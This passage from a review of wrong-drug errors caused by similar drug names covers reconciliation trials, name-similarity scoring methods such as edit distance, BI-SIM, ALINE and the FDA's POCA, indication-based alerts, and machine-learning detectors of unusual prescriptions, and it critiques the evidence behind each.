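A Swiss trial gives a very different impression. Ceschi, Noseda and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Medication Reconciliation at Hospital Admission on 30-Day Returns to Hospital*, compared physicians' lists with fuller histories taken by pharmacy staff. Of the 830 patients with any discrepancy, 435 (52%) had at least one "incorrect medication name" among their regular medicines. The report does not define that term, so the figure is not much use for estimating how often one drug was recorded in place of another. It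 may include cases where the physician recorded a different brand of the same drug, which would be a much less serious mistake.

Error categories can also hide a wrong drug. *Impacts of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on discrepancies* (Hammad, Khaled and colleagues, 2025) describes a Jordanian patient who took the antidepressant sertraline at home. At admission, a doctor ordered citalopram, another antidepressant. Both drugs ended up on the patient's chart, and the researchers classed the error as a duplication.

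None of these studies counts swaps caused by similar names. Lambert's automated method looks for similar names but leaves out reconciliation orders. Name confusion probably accounts for a few per cent of reconciliation errors at most, but nobody has measured it directly. A hospital could start measuring it by finding patients with both an omitted drug and an added one, then checking whether the two names are alike.

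Drug swaps can matter even if they are a small share of errors, because a swap can both deprive the patient of a needed drug and add a harmful one, whereas a patient who misses a vitamin for a week will usually be fine. At Kyushu, four of the wrong-drug errors that Tsuji and colleagues sorted by similarity caused moderate harm. Three of those four involved drugs with different uses, although such swaps were much rarer than swaps between drugs with the same use. It is plausible that swaps between drugs with different uses are more likely to cause harm, but four cases are too few to establish this.

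### Whether reconciliation reduces harm

Reconciliation seems to make medication lists more accurate. Cochrane's *What interventions improve the accuracy and continuity of medication lists* reviewed 25 randomised trials with 6,995 participants. Pharmacists did the reconciliation in nearly all of them. When the reviewers combined 20 of the trials, patients who had reconciliation were about half as likely to have a discrepancy (risk ratio 0.53), but the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

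The evidence on harm is weaker still. The review's estimated risk ratio for preventable drug injuries was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 1.57, which is consistent with anything from a 91% reduction to a 57% increase. Reconciliation probably made little or no difference to unplanned readmissions. The search for trials ended in January 2018, so the review does not cover later studies.

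Ceschi and colleagues ran a trial in two Swiss hospitals with 1,702 patients who were at least 85 years old or took more than ten medicines. Reconciliation took a median of 55 minutes per patient. Within 30 days of discharge, 39.3% of the reconciliation group had an unplanned return to hospital, compared with 39.5% of the control group.

A serious flaw in the trial weakens its evidence that reconciliation does not prevent returns to hospital. Of the 1,362 patients assigned to reconciliation, 496 never received it, and the final comparison left them out. Among the patients compared, 29% of the reconciliation group were both very old and taking more than ten medicines, compared with 17% of the control group. If these patients were more likely to return to hospital anyway, the imbalance could have hidden a benefit.

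Hammad and colleagues found a large benefit in a much smaller 2018 trial of older patients in Jordan. Within 30 days, 18 of 63 patients in the reconciliation group (28.6%) had been readmitted, compared with 30 of 63 in the control group (47.6%). Emergency visits were lower by a similar amount. Drug-related harm affected 10 patients in one group and 14 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. If reconciliation had prevented so many readmissions, it would probably have reduced drug-related harm more clearly, so chance may also explain part of the drop in readmissions.

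A larger, non-randomised study, *Evaluation of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation at county hospitals in China*, found that 65.7% of patients who had reconciliation left hospital with at least one discrepancy in their medication list, compared with 79.8% of those who did not have it. Readmission rates were similar, at 9.6% and 10.4% respectively.

Reconciliation may prevent some injuries without much effect on these totals. Patients return to hospital for many reasons unrelated to their medication lists, and many discrepancies are harmless. Kovačević and colleagues judged that 41% of the unintentional discrepancies they found could have caused harm. Name swaps are such a small part of the problem that even a perfect name check would probably not change readmission rates enough for a trial to detect. A trial of such a check would need to count the wrong drugs the check stopped before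 patients took them.

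## Scoring how alike two names are

The simplest automated check for name confusion computes a similarity score for two drug names. A program can compare a given name with thousands of others and return the closest, including some that a person might miss. Several methods exist for computing the score, and their results can conflict for the same pair.

### Counting edits

To find the edit distance between two names, the fewest letters to insert, delete or replace, a program starts with the beginnings of the names and works towards the ends. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of one name and the first j letters of the other, then D(i, j) is the smallest of these three numbers:

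- D(i−1, j) + 1, for deleting a letter
- D(i, j−1) + 1, for inserting a letter
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if the two current letters match and 1 if one must replace the other

The distance between a name and an empty string is the name's length, which gives the program its starting values.

Hydralazine and hydroxyzine both have 11 letters, starting with "hydr" and ending with "zine". Only the middle differs, and replacing "ala" with "oxy" takes three edits, so the edit distance is 3. Metformin and metronidazole both start with "met", but the shortest way to turn metformin into metronidazole takes five replacements and four insertions, for a distance of 9.

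Long names tend to have larger distances because they have more letters, so many programs divide the distance by the length of the longer name. The result runs from 0 for identical names to 1 for names with nothing in common. It is 3/11, or 0.27, for the first pair and 9/13, or 0.69, for the second.

### Counting shared letter pairs

Another method breaks each name into overlapping pairs of letters and counts how many the names share. The Dice coefficient turns this count into a score between 0 and 1:

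Dice = 2C / (A + B)

The score is twice the number of pairs of adjacent letters that two names share, divided by the total number of pairs in both names. Hydralazine has the pairs hy, yd, dr, ra, al, la, az, zi, in, and ne. Hydroxyzine has hy, yd, dr, ro, ox, xy, yz, zi, in, and ne. They share six pairs, so the score is 12/20, or 0.6. Metformin has eight pairs and metronidazole has twelve, but they share only "me" and "et", so the score is 4/20, or 0.2.

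*Automatic identification of confusable drug names* (Kondrak and Dorr, 2006) describes several faults in this method. Verelan and Virilon look much alike but score 0, because they share no pair of neighbouring letters. Xanex and Nexan score a perfect 1, because the method ignores the order of the pairs. The first letter also counts for less than most others, since it belongs to only one pair. This is a serious weakness for drug names, because 74% of the confused pairs of names in the study began with the same letter, compared with 6.5% of random pairs.

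Their own measure, BI-SIM, is meant to fix all three faults. It repeats the first letter at the start of each name so that this letter counts twice. It then matches letter pairs in order, giving 1 point if both letters agree and half a point if only one does, and divides the highest possible total by the length of the longer name. Hydralazine and hydroxyzine have seven full matches and two half matches (ra with ro, az with yz), so they score 8/11. Metformin and metronidazole have three full matches and five half matches, so they score 5.5/13.

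| Measure | Hydralazine and hydroxyzine | Metformin and metronidazole |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 3 | 9 |
| Edit distance divided by length | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Dice coefficient | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| BI-SIM | 0.73 | 0.42 |

In the two edit-distance rows, a lower number means the names are more alike. The first pair is more alike on all four measures, but the measures vary in how far apart they place the names in the second pair.

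### Comparing sounds

Names that sound alike can be spelled differently. Xanax, for anxiety, and Zantac, a brand name long used for a stomach-acid drug, start with different letters but the same "z" sound. Soundex, an old method, keeps a word's first letter and converts the rest to digits, giving similar consonants the same digit. It is too crude for drug names. Kondrak and Dorr point out that it gives "pulpit" and "phlebotomy" the same code but fails to match "knight" with "night".

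Kondrak's program ALINE compares names by how the mouth makes their sounds. It first converts both names into phonetic symbols, then gives each sound numbers for features such as where in the mouth the speaker forms it, how far the airway is open, and whether the vocal cords vibrate. An "n", for example, has 0.85 for place, 0.6 for openness, and 1 for both voice and nasality. To compare two sounds, the program multiplies the difference in each feature by a weight and subtracts the sum from a maximum score. It subtracts a little more if either sound is a vowel, because consonants matter more to how similar words seem. The program then lines up the two names to get the highest total, with a penalty for each unmatched sound, and divides that total by the length of the longer name.

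A score based on sound depends on the language. Klonopin and clonidine begin with the same sound in English, but Kondrak and Dorr note that people are less likely to confuse them in a language where "c" and "k" sound different. Converting names to phonetic symbols is also approximate. Their program used about 30 simple rules, and English spelling is irregular enough that it will transcribe some names incorrectly.

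### Testing the measures on real mix-ups

Lambert, Lin and colleagues (1999), in *Similarity as a Risk Factor in Drug Name Confusion Errors*, tested 22 similarity measures on 1,127 pairs of names from error reports and on 1,127 random pairs made by shuffling the same names. The confused pairs had an average Dice coefficient of 0.42 and an average edit distance of about 4, compared with 0.07 and about 9 for the random pairs. By these measures, hydralazine and hydroxyzine are a typical confused pair, while metformin and metronidazole are about as far apart in edit distance as two random names.

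The best single measure was a version of the Dice coefficient that compared runs of three letters and added two blanks before each name to give the beginning more weight. It correctly flagged 92% of the confused pairs and wrongly flagged about 6% of the random ones. It would flag metformin and metronidazole because they share their first three letters. But its cut-off was so low that it would also flag any two 11-letter names with the same first two letters.

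A formula combining three measures did slightly better, with a sensitivity of 93.7% and a specificity of 95.9%. But half the pairs in the test were real mix-ups, whereas nearly all pairs of drug names are harmless, so a larger share of the formula's flags would be wrong in practice. Kondrak and Dorr cite a count of 4,400 one-word drug names. If a program compared one name with all of them, a specificity of 95.9% would mean about 180 false alarms. Lambert and colleagues mistakenly give the share of harmless names that the formula flags, one in 24, as the share of flagged names that are harmless. They acknowledge, however, that most flags would be wrong at realistic error rates, and recommend that experts review the output.

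Kondrak and Dorr used a test closer to the way a reviewer works. For each name, their program listed the ten most similar names, and they measured what share of the known confusable names appeared on that list. They ran the test on 582 names from an American error-reporting programme. They also ran it on 83 proposed names for which FDA pharmacists had picked out likely sound-alikes, with the program searching for these among 2,596 drug names.

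| Measure | Found in top ten, error reports | Found in top ten, sound-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient | 64% | 36% |
| Edit distance divided by length | 78% | 56% |
| BI-SIM | 82% | 48% |
| ALINE | 75% | 58% |
| Average of four measures | 86% | 65% |

The average in the last row combines BI-SIM, ALINE, edit distance and the number of shared opening letters. Kondrak and Dorr chose this combination after trying many others, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated. Combining measures should still help, because they miss different names. For a drug called Banix, ALINE ranked Bidex second and Lasix 44th, while edit distance ranked Lasix sixth and Bidex 26th.

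Any list of reasonable length would miss some reported mix-ups. Error reports showed that the painkiller Toradol had been confused with Inderal, a heart drug, but BI-SIM ranked Inderal 151st among the names most like Toradol. Most names in the first test had only one known partner, so nearly all the names in each list of ten were ones that nobody had reported as confused with the drug in question.

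### The FDA's POCA software

The software that the FDA uses to screen proposed brand names grew out of Kondrak and Dorr's work. Its name is Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis, or POCA. It gives each pair of names a spelling score and a sound score from 0 to 100, and the combined score is the average of the two:

POCA score = (spelling score + sound score) / 2

The sound score comes from ALINE. The spelling score combines several measures, including the number of matching letters at the start, the letters that match in the same position, and the longest run of letters the names share. In December 2016 the FDA changed the spelling score to put more weight on the beginning of the name, especially the first three letters, because electronic prescribing had changed the kinds of errors people were reporting. Anyone can use the software for free through the FDA's *Phonetic and Orthographic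 Computer Analysis (POCA) Program* page, where they can search marketed drugs and adopted generic names.

| Combined score | Similarity | How the FDA treats a proposed brand name |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | High | Treats it as a concern, since different strengths often do not prevent a mix-up |
| 55 to 69 | Moderate | Looks for shared strengths, doses and letters |
| Below 55 | Low | Generally accepts it, unless other evidence points to confusion |

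The FDA says it based the threshold of 55 on validation work, but no score sharply separates safe names from unsafe ones. The agency's 2014 draft started the moderate band at 50, according to *What's in a Drug Name?*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

Shangraw (2004), in *Phonetic Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) System*, reported that an early version of POCA found 92.5% of the names that FDA reviewers had flagged in their 100 most recent reviews. The FDA had asked for at least 75%. This is good evidence that the software can flag the names that experts flag, but those may not be the names that people actually confuse.

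### How documented pairs score

In *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, Karet (2023), a scientist at the office that chooses American generic names, ran POCA on 95 pairs of generic names with a history of being confused. The FDA or ISMP recommends tall man lettering for these pairs, which contained 142 different names.

The average score was 69.5, just under the threshold for high similarity. Hydroxyprogesterone and medroxyprogesterone, both hormones, scored highest at 90. Pentobarbital and phenobarbital, both sedatives, scored 89. Metformin and metronidazole scored lowest at 46, which the FDA would class as low similarity. About 31% of the pairs shared a stem, so in most pairs the resemblance came from other parts of the names.

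Only 46 of the 95 pairs (48%) scored 70 or more, so a hospital that set its alarm at 70 would miss about half of these documented pairs. It would probably miss a larger share of the full ISMP list, because people recommend tall man lettering mainly for names that look alike. Brand-name pairs may be even harder to catch. An earlier study that Karet cites found that most of the brand-name pairs on the same lists had moderate scores and a quarter had low ones.

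Lowering the alarm threshold to 55 would catch 94% of Karet's pairs but cause far more false alarms, and there are already too many at 70. Karet compared each of the 142 names with other marketed drugs and found an average of 11.2 that scored 70 or more. Dopamine had 52 such matches, and clonidine had 33. For 72% of the names, at least one other drug scored higher than the name's listed partner.

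These figures suggest that roughly one in 17 high scores points to a documented mix-up. The 46 high-scoring pairs give each name an average of about 0.65 documented partners, compared with 11.2 high-scoring names. Some of the other names have probably caused mistakes too, since error lists are incomplete and Karet left out pairs that involve brand names, but staff are unlikely to regularly confuse dopamine with 52 other drugs.

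A high false-alarm rate matters less to a naming committee than to a hospital, because the committee can ask the company for another name, while the hospital has to use the names that already exist. Karet reports that the committee typically rejects candidates with as many conflicts as the average name in the study. About 63% of Karet's names date from before 1980, and none was adopted after the committee began using POCA in 2018. That could mean newer names are safer, but newer drugs have also had less time to cause errors and get onto a list.

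Averaging can also hide a strong resemblance. Mix-ups between the opioids morphine and hydromorphone have killed patients, but the pair's combined score is only 56, the average of 76 for spelling and 36 for sound. The FDA's guidance mentions that a score of 70 or more on either part alone is also a concern, and that rule would catch this pair. A hospital that adopted the rule would get more false alarms, however, because it would flag other pairs in addition to all those with an average above 70.

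### What a score leaves out

Two names with a low similarity score can still cause errors. Metformin and metronidazole, for example, both come in 500 mg tablets, and typing "met" brings up both, so a prescriber can click on the wrong line. The Nashville nurse made this kind of mistake, taking out vecuronium after typing "VE". The FDA warns of a similar risk when pharmacies store drugs in alphabetical order.

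Different strengths can be mistaken for each other. "15 mg" sounds like "50 mg", and "10.0 mg" can look like "100 mg". POCA's developers planned to add strengths, dosing intervals and routes to its database, but had not done so by 2004.

The most important factor that a similarity score omits is probably how often each drug is used. Suppose prescribers at a hospital mean to order drug A 10,000 times a year and drug B 20 times, and they pick the wrong one of the two once in a thousand orders. About 10 orders meant for A will be entered as B. About a third of the roughly 30 orders for B will then be wrong, while almost every order for A will be right. An order for the rarer drug therefore deserves much more suspicion, even though the similarity score is the same whichever drug was ordered.

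Experiments on word recognition also suggest that frequency matters. Kondrak and Dorr cite research showing that similar words compete in a listener's mind, common ones more strongly than rare ones. Listeners seem to rely most on the beginning of a word. When people speak or write, they are especially likely to swap words that are alike in both form and meaning. That could help explain some of the low-scoring pairs in Karet's study, such as olanzapine and quetiapine (54), which are both antipsychotics, and alprazolam and clonazepam (50), which both treat panic attacks.

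Confusion also depends on the person and the surroundings, which one score for a pair of names cannot reflect. In *Listen Carefully* (Lambert, Dickey and colleagues, 2010), doctors, nurses, pharmacists and laypeople identified spoken drug names more accurately when the background noise was quieter relative to the voice. At Kyushu, similar names may have misled the nurses, but Tsuji and colleagues found no such effect among pharmacists, who missed 12% of errors when the names were not similar and 9% when they were.

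### Measures that learn from examples

A program could in principle learn from past mix-ups which resemblances are dangerous. Some older measures already do this in a small way. Lambert and colleagues fitted the weights in their three-measure formula to reported errors, and Kondrak and Dorr adjusted ALINE's settings on known confused pairs before the sound-alike test.

More recent work has mostly refined the older measures. In *Soft Bigram distance for names matching*, Hadwan, Al-Hagery and colleagues (2021) compare letter pairs using nine adjustable weights, so that a program can, for instance, treat swapped letters as a smaller difference than replaced ones. They tested the method mainly on people's names and common misspellings, although a related measure was designed for drug names. Their main evidence is that the method gives higher scores to pairs that should match. This is weak evidence,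 because a measure that gave every pair a perfect score would do even better on that test without distinguishing pairs that should match from pairs that should not.

Error lists give a program little more to learn from, because they don't show how many mistakes occurred or how often the drugs were used safely. A language model could use other knowledge, such as what each drug treats, but it would then be doing more than comparing names.

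### Using a score to suggest names

Similarity scores are better at suggesting what a misspelt name might mean. Tissot and Dobson (2019), in *Combining string and phonetic similarity matching to identify misspelt names of drugs*, searched Brazilian medical records for misspellings and found 231 versions of fluoxetine, an antidepressant. They accepted a word as a misspelling only if it passed both a spelling threshold and a sound threshold. The method averaged 0.963 for 20 drugs on a scale that combines the share of misspellings found with the share of matches that were correct, where 1 is perfect. Accepting any word within three letters of the drug's name scored 0.958, so the more complex method added little. Many of the mistakes seemed to come from beginnings and endings that different drugs share.

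The "tiazepam" on the Pennsylvania patient's home list shows how such a program could help or go wrong. The Dice coefficient ranks diazepam first (0.86), followed by oxazepam (0.71), a related sedative, and then temazepam (0.67), the drug the patient actually took. BI-SIM gives more weight to the first letter and moves temazepam (0.78) up to second place, behind diazepam (0.81).

Both measures still rank the wrong drug first, so a program that automatically corrected the spelling to the closest name would repeat the nurse's mistake. A similarity score is best used to suggest which other drugs to consider. A program that displayed the closest few names would show the nurse temazepam, and the nurse could then ask what the patient takes the pill for or call the pharmacy that dispensed it.

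## Checking the drug against the patient's diagnoses

The reason a patient takes a drug often shows which of two similarly named drugs was intended. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine relieves itching, so an order for hydralazine looks suspicious if the patient has itching and normal blood pressure. The condition a drug is meant to treat is called its indication. Software can look for the indication in the problem list, the part of an electronic record where clinicians enter a patient's conditions under standard codes.

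### Pairs that the indication can tell apart

Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Potential for Using Drug Indications*, tested whether indications could distinguish 33 pairs of drug names that the FDA had reported as confusable. They collected all 432 FDA-approved uses of the drugs and found that the indication distinguished 26 of the pairs (79%). Even a general description of the condition, such as "arthritis", distinguished 25 pairs, which is encouraging because problem lists rarely contain more detail than that.

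In the other seven pairs, both drugs treat the same conditions, so the diagnosis can't reveal a swap. These pairs include the diabetes drugs glipizide and glyburide, the diabetes drugs tolazamide and tolbutamide, the steroids prednisone and prednisolone, and the cancer drugs vinblastine and vincristine. Such pairs are fairly common, since about 31% of Karet's documented pairs share a stem and drugs with the same stem usually have similar uses. Some of these swaps would do little harm. But a normal dose of vinblastine is several times a normal dose of vincristine, so confusing those two can kill a patient. A check on the dose could catch that error.

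The figure of 26 is probably a little high, because it includes nicardipine and nifedipine, which doctors both use for high blood pressure. A patient may also have a reason to take either drug in a pair. If someone has both high blood pressure and itching, hydralazine and hydroxyzine fit the problem list equally well.

Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues propose that prescribers write the indication on each prescription. A pharmacist who reads "hydralazine for itching" can then see the mistake even if the patient also has a condition that hydralazine treats. A problem list is weaker evidence because it doesn't connect each condition to a particular drug.

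The study left out off-label uses (those the FDA has not approved) on the grounds that they would rarely make two confusable drugs harder to distinguish, since nobody prescribes, say, an antibiotic for high blood pressure. That seems right, but off-label uses can still cause false alarms. Doctors prescribe metformin, a diabetes drug, for polycystic ovary syndrome, and a program that listed only the approved use would flag every such order. A false alarm also occurs when a patient's diabetes is missing from the problem list.

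### An indication alert, step by step

An indication alert appears when a prescriber orders a drug and the patient's problem list contains no condition that the drug treats. For example, if a prescriber wants metronidazole for an infection, types "met", and clicks on metformin by mistake, the alert appears unless the problem list includes a condition that metformin treats.

1. The software looks up the conditions that would justify metformin, mainly diabetes.
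2. It searches the patient's problem list for any of them. If it finds one, the order goes ahead without a prompt.
3. If it finds none, it displays a prompt with one or more conditions that metformin treats.
4. The prescriber can add one of these conditions to the problem list with a click, dismiss the prompt, or cancel the order.
5. A prescriber who notices the mistake cancels metformin and orders metronidazole.

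The prompt does not mention metronidazole or warn about similar names. Hospitals introduced these alerts to make problem lists more complete, and catching wrong drugs is a side benefit. The alerts probably catch them because the interruption, with the word "diabetes" on the screen, makes the prescriber look at the order again.

The alert misses errors in two situations. If the patient with the infection also has diabetes, no prompt appears. Hospitals also use these alerts mainly for drugs with few indications, because a drug with dozens of uses will match a diagnosis on almost any patient's list. The University of Illinois hospital in Chicago had alerts for metformin and hydralazine but not for metronidazole or hydroxyzine. It could therefore catch metformin ordered in place of metronidazole, but not the reverse.

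### Six years of alerts in Chicago

Galanter and colleagues (2014) studied the Illinois alerts in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry*. They had no observers watching prescribers, so they inferred from the order records when an alert had stopped a mistake. A program searched for cases in which a prescriber started an order, left it unfinished, and within five minutes ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient. Two clinicians then read each chart separately, and if either found a plausible reason for the first drug, the case did not count as an error.

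| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts | 127,458 |
| Orders abandoned after an alert | 2,410 |
| Similar-sounding drug ordered within five minutes | 731 |
| Confirmed as errors by both clinicians | 176 |

The clinicians also excluded orders written during medication reconciliation. The reconciliation screen listed medicines alphabetically, so a prescriber who cancelled metformin and then ordered metronidazole might simply have been working down the list. The exclusion was sensible, but it means the study provides no direct evidence about alerts during reconciliation.

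The alerts intercepted 176 errors, or 1.4 per thousand alerts, but 100 of these involved two forms of the same drug, fluticasone. Prescribers who wanted the nasal spray had started to order another form. These mistakes are worth catching, but they are not wrong-drug errors. The remaining 76 come to about 0.6 per thousand alerts, or one in 1,700. Some of them are below.

| Order cancelled | Order completed | Errors | Alerts for the cancelled drug |
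|---|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol | Metoclopramide | 16 | 9,936 |
| Nitroprusside | Nitroglycerin | 6 | 19 |
| Hydralazine | Diphenhydramine | 6 | 4,346 |
| Propranolol | Propofol | 5 | 2,931 |
| Metformin | Metronidazole | 3 | 6,148 |
| Hydralazine | Hydroxyzine | 2 | 4,346 |

An order for a rarely prescribed drug deserves more suspicion. For example, prescribers at this hospital seldom ordered nitroprusside, and nearly a third of its alerts caught an error.

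Only 3 of the study's 39 name pairs were on the ISMP list at the time, partly because the list is incomplete and partly because some of these errors probably had little to do with names. The program's threshold for similarity was low enough to pair atorvastatin with multivitamin. It also counted three switches from nimodipine, a drug for patients with bleeding around the brain, to famotidine, a drug for stomach acid. Members of the same research group later noted that the two drugs were next to each other on an order form for neurosurgery patients, so prescribers may have clicked on the wrong line.

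The study also had no comparison period without alerts. Prescribers sometimes notice a slip unaided, and they would have caught some of the 176 errors without a prompt.

### The two-system study

Lambert's later study did compare periods with and without alerts. It covered three NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals and Northwestern Medicine's hospitals and clinics in and around Chicago, from 33 weeks before the alerts began to 65 weeks after. Together, the two health systems had alerts for 225 drugs. At Northwestern, the alert interrupted the order, and only senior doctors received it. In New York, the alert was an extra field on the order form that the prescriber had to fill in before finishing.

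The study used two automatic measures of errors that prescribers correct themselves:

- **Abandon-and-reorder:** the measure behind the earlier rate of 2.8 errors per thousand orders, in which a prescriber drops an unsigned order and switches to a drug with a similar name within ten minutes.
- **Retract-and-reorder:** the same pattern with the same time limits, except that the prescriber signs the first order before cancelling it.

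Both measures also have a wrong-patient version, in which the prescriber drops an order and then places the same order for another patient. The rates below are per 100,000 orders with no matching condition on the patient's problem list.

| Event | Before alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Condition added to the problem list | 19,873 | 65,325 |
| Wrong-drug abandon-and-reorder | 280 | 373 |
| Wrong-patient abandon-and-reorder | 156 | 276 |

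The alerts served their original purpose very well. With alerts on, prescribers added a condition in about two-thirds of these cases, which suggests that most alerts were caused by an incomplete list, not a wrong drug. Prescribers added nearly 500 more conditions for each additional wrong-drug event.

A fuller list should cause fewer false alarms, provided the new entries are right. Clinicians checked a sample of the new entries against patients' charts and judged 88% accurate in New York and 90% at Northwestern. The rest are a concern because a hurried prescriber who has picked metformin by mistake could click on "diabetes" just to clear the prompt. The record would then contain a wrong drug and a false diagnosis that appears to justify it, and anyone who later compared the two would find nothing wrong.

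### More errors caught, or more orders disturbed?

Lambert interprets the rise from 280 to 373 as an improvement in safety, treating each abandoned order as an error the prescriber caught. But a prescriber can abandon an order for other reasons. For example, a prescriber might start to order one statin, be interrupted by the prompt, and decide on another. Because the two names share a stem, the program could count this as a wrong-drug event.

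In the Illinois study, which used a similar rule, clinicians confirmed 176 of the 731 suspected errors, or 24%. Lambert did not check the wrong-drug events against charts, and describes their positive predictive value as undetermined. The alerts caught about one additional wrong drug per 4,300 prompts if a quarter of the 93 extra events were real errors, or one per 1,100 if all of them were.

Retract-and-reorder is much more accurate at detecting wrong-patient orders than wrong-drug orders. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* reports that 76% of the wrong-patient events it detected were real errors, which researchers confirmed by phoning the prescribers. The difference is probably because prescribers often have good reasons to choose a different drug for the same patient, but few to cancel an order and place the identical one for another patient minutes later.

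The share of orders for the study drugs that prescribers abandoned for any reason barely changed at Northwestern, from 10.1% to 10.2%. At one large New York hospital it rose from 10.3% to 11.7%, or about 1,400 more abandoned orders per 100,000. Suspected errors could account for only a small part of that increase. The alerts may have interrupted many correct orders there, although the pandemic reached New York during the study and disrupted prescribing in other ways.

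If alerts catch errors before prescribers sign, they should retract fewer signed orders. Lambert expected this but found no immediate change in wrong-drug retractions. A statistical analysis showed a slow decline afterwards, but it fitted the data poorly. This is weak evidence against the alerts, because retractions were rare to begin with and the measure misses any signed error that the prescriber doesn't notice within ten minutes.

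The alerts probably catch some wrong drugs, since the rise in abandoned-and-reordered drugs was larger than chance would easily explain and the Illinois charts show that some of these events are real errors. They likely catch closer to one error per several thousand alerts than one per thousand. A chart review of abandoned orders from before and after the alerts began would give a much firmer answer.

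### Searching old records for mistakes

An alert can catch an error only if the prescriber reacts to it. *Automated detection of wrong-drug prescribing errors* (Lambert, Galanter and colleagues, 2019) looked for errors that nobody had caught at the time. The study used eight years of orders from the Illinois hospital, with diagnoses taken from its billing records instead of the problem list.

Their program treated a drug as justified if it treats one of the patient's diagnoses, or if the patient had previously taken another drug with mostly the same uses. It flagged an unjustified order when it found a similarly named drug that the prescriber had probably meant. To reduce false alarms, the researchers excluded drugs with too many uses, drugs that a patient had received more than once, and patients with few billing records. These exclusions left only 488,481 of the 5.7 million orders.

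The program flagged 2,404 orders, and clinicians reviewed 506 of them. They confirmed 61 errors, for a positive predictive value of 12.1%. Most of the confirmed errors involved names that were very much alike:

| Similarity score (0 to 1) | Orders flagged | Reviewed | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 or more | 58 | 57 | 40 | 70% |
| Below 0.61 | 2,346 | 449 | 21 | 5% |

The 12.1% figure is too high for the program as a whole, because the clinicians reviewed nearly all the high-similarity flags but only about a fifth of the rest. If the unreviewed orders contained errors at the same rate as reviewed ones with similar scores, the 2,404 flags included about 140 errors, or 6%. A review took 3.3 minutes on average, so a clinician reviewing every flag would spend nearly an hour for each error found.

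Reviewing only the most similar names would take about five minutes per error, but it would miss the errors among less similar pairs, which by the same estimate were about 100 of the 140. The figure of 100 is uncertain because it depends on only 21 confirmed cases.

The reviewers noticed one easily removed cause of false alarms. In 136 of the 506 cases, the drug that the program suggested did not come in the form ordered, and none of those cases was a real error. For example, the program might suggest that a prescriber who ordered timolol eye drops had meant tramadol, a painkiller that does not come as eye drops. Excluding these cases raises the share of confirmed errors in the reviewed sample from 12.1% to 16.5%.

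Missing diagnoses are harder to deal with. Hospitals often don't bill for constipation, insomnia, itching, heartburn or pain, so the records contain no reason for many ordinary drugs. The researchers had to exclude some of these drugs. Temazepam, the sleeping pill in the Pennsylvania case, would be hard to check this way because billing records tend to omit insomnia.

Still, the program found errors that other methods had missed. Twelve patients had an order for valganciclovir when the prescriber had apparently meant valacyclovir, another antiviral drug. Nine had an order for cycloserine, a tuberculosis drug, in place of ciclosporin, which prevents rejection of a transplanted organ. Of the 29 kinds of mix-up the program found, 9 had never appeared in a published case report. After the group first found the cycloserine errors, the hospital added a live alert for that pair of drugs.

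Checking drugs against billing codes for diagnoses may be most useful for showing a hospital which drug names its own staff confuse. The codes arrive after treatment, so the check comes too late to protect the patient whose order it flags, and nobody knows how many errors it misses.

### Drugs that are unusual for the patient

The methods above depend on people to write down which conditions justify each drug, but a program can learn this from past prescriptions. MedGuard, a system developed in Taiwan, learned which drugs go with which diagnoses from 1.3 billion prescriptions in the national insurance database. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports an accuracy of over 80% and a sensitivity of 80% to 96% in validation at five Taiwanese hospitals. These figures cover unjustified prescriptions in general, because the system flags any drug that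 the patient's diagnoses and other recorded information do not justify. A missing diagnosis can set off an alert just as a wrong drug can.

*Better medicine through machine learning* describes a broader method, outlier detection, in which a program uses historical data to estimate how likely an order is for a patient with given characteristics and flags the order if that probability is very small. Nobody has to anticipate the error, so an order for cycloserine in a kidney transplant patient would stand out even if no one had noticed that people confuse the drug with ciclosporin.

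MedAware, from an Israeli company, is the best-studied commercial system of this kind. Researchers have tested it on old records and in live use:

- Schiff and colleagues ran it on the records of 747,985 outpatients, and it produced 15,693 alerts. Reviewers read 300 charts and found that about 75% of the alerts pointed to a possible medication error, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system* (2017), a summary from the US government's patient-safety website. They judged about three-quarters of those valid alerts clinically useful, or a little over half of all alerts.
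- *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020) used outpatient records from two academic medical centres. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of alerts clinically valid. The centres' existing warning software would not have produced 68.2% of the system's alerts.
- Segal and colleagues studied it in clinical practice. It raised 282 alerts on 78,017 prescriptions, and prescribers stopped or changed 135 of them, or 48% of those with an alert. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* cites these results, but notes that the report did not explain how the system learns, probably for commercial reasons.

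These figures look far better than the retrospective detector's 12.1%, but they measure something different. Lambert and colleagues counted an alarm as correct only if the prescriber had ordered the wrong drug because of a similar name. The MedAware reviewers also accepted alarms about other problems, such as an unusual dose. The results show that the system can raise sensible concerns without interrupting many orders, but not how many name confusions it would catch.

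Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *Machine learning for medication error detection* and found the same gap in the wider field. Methods of this type often had a positive predictive value above 75%, but researchers had not systematically measured the share of errors the methods caught. Training a model on known errors is also difficult because the examples are unreliable. One team used orders that prescribers had cancelled as mistakes for its examples, but only about 70% of those were true medication errors.

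Google Research's *A Step Towards Protecting Patients from Medication Errors* (2020) also cautions that models trained on past orders reproduce what doctors usually prescribe and have not learned what is best or how drugs work. Such a model can therefore flag a correct but rare treatment and miss a wrong drug that many similar patients take. When the Pennsylvania nurse copied amlodipine as amiodarone, an outlier detector might well have missed the error if the patient was elderly and had heart disease.

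### Finding the reason in the notes

Clinical notes often contain reasons for a prescription that problem lists and billing codes leave out. A doctor may write that a patient takes hydroxyzine for itching without entering itching as a diagnosis. Notes are also available sooner than billing codes, so a program that could read them might warn the prescriber before the patient takes the drug. Lambert and colleagues suggested this in 2019 as the next step for their detector.

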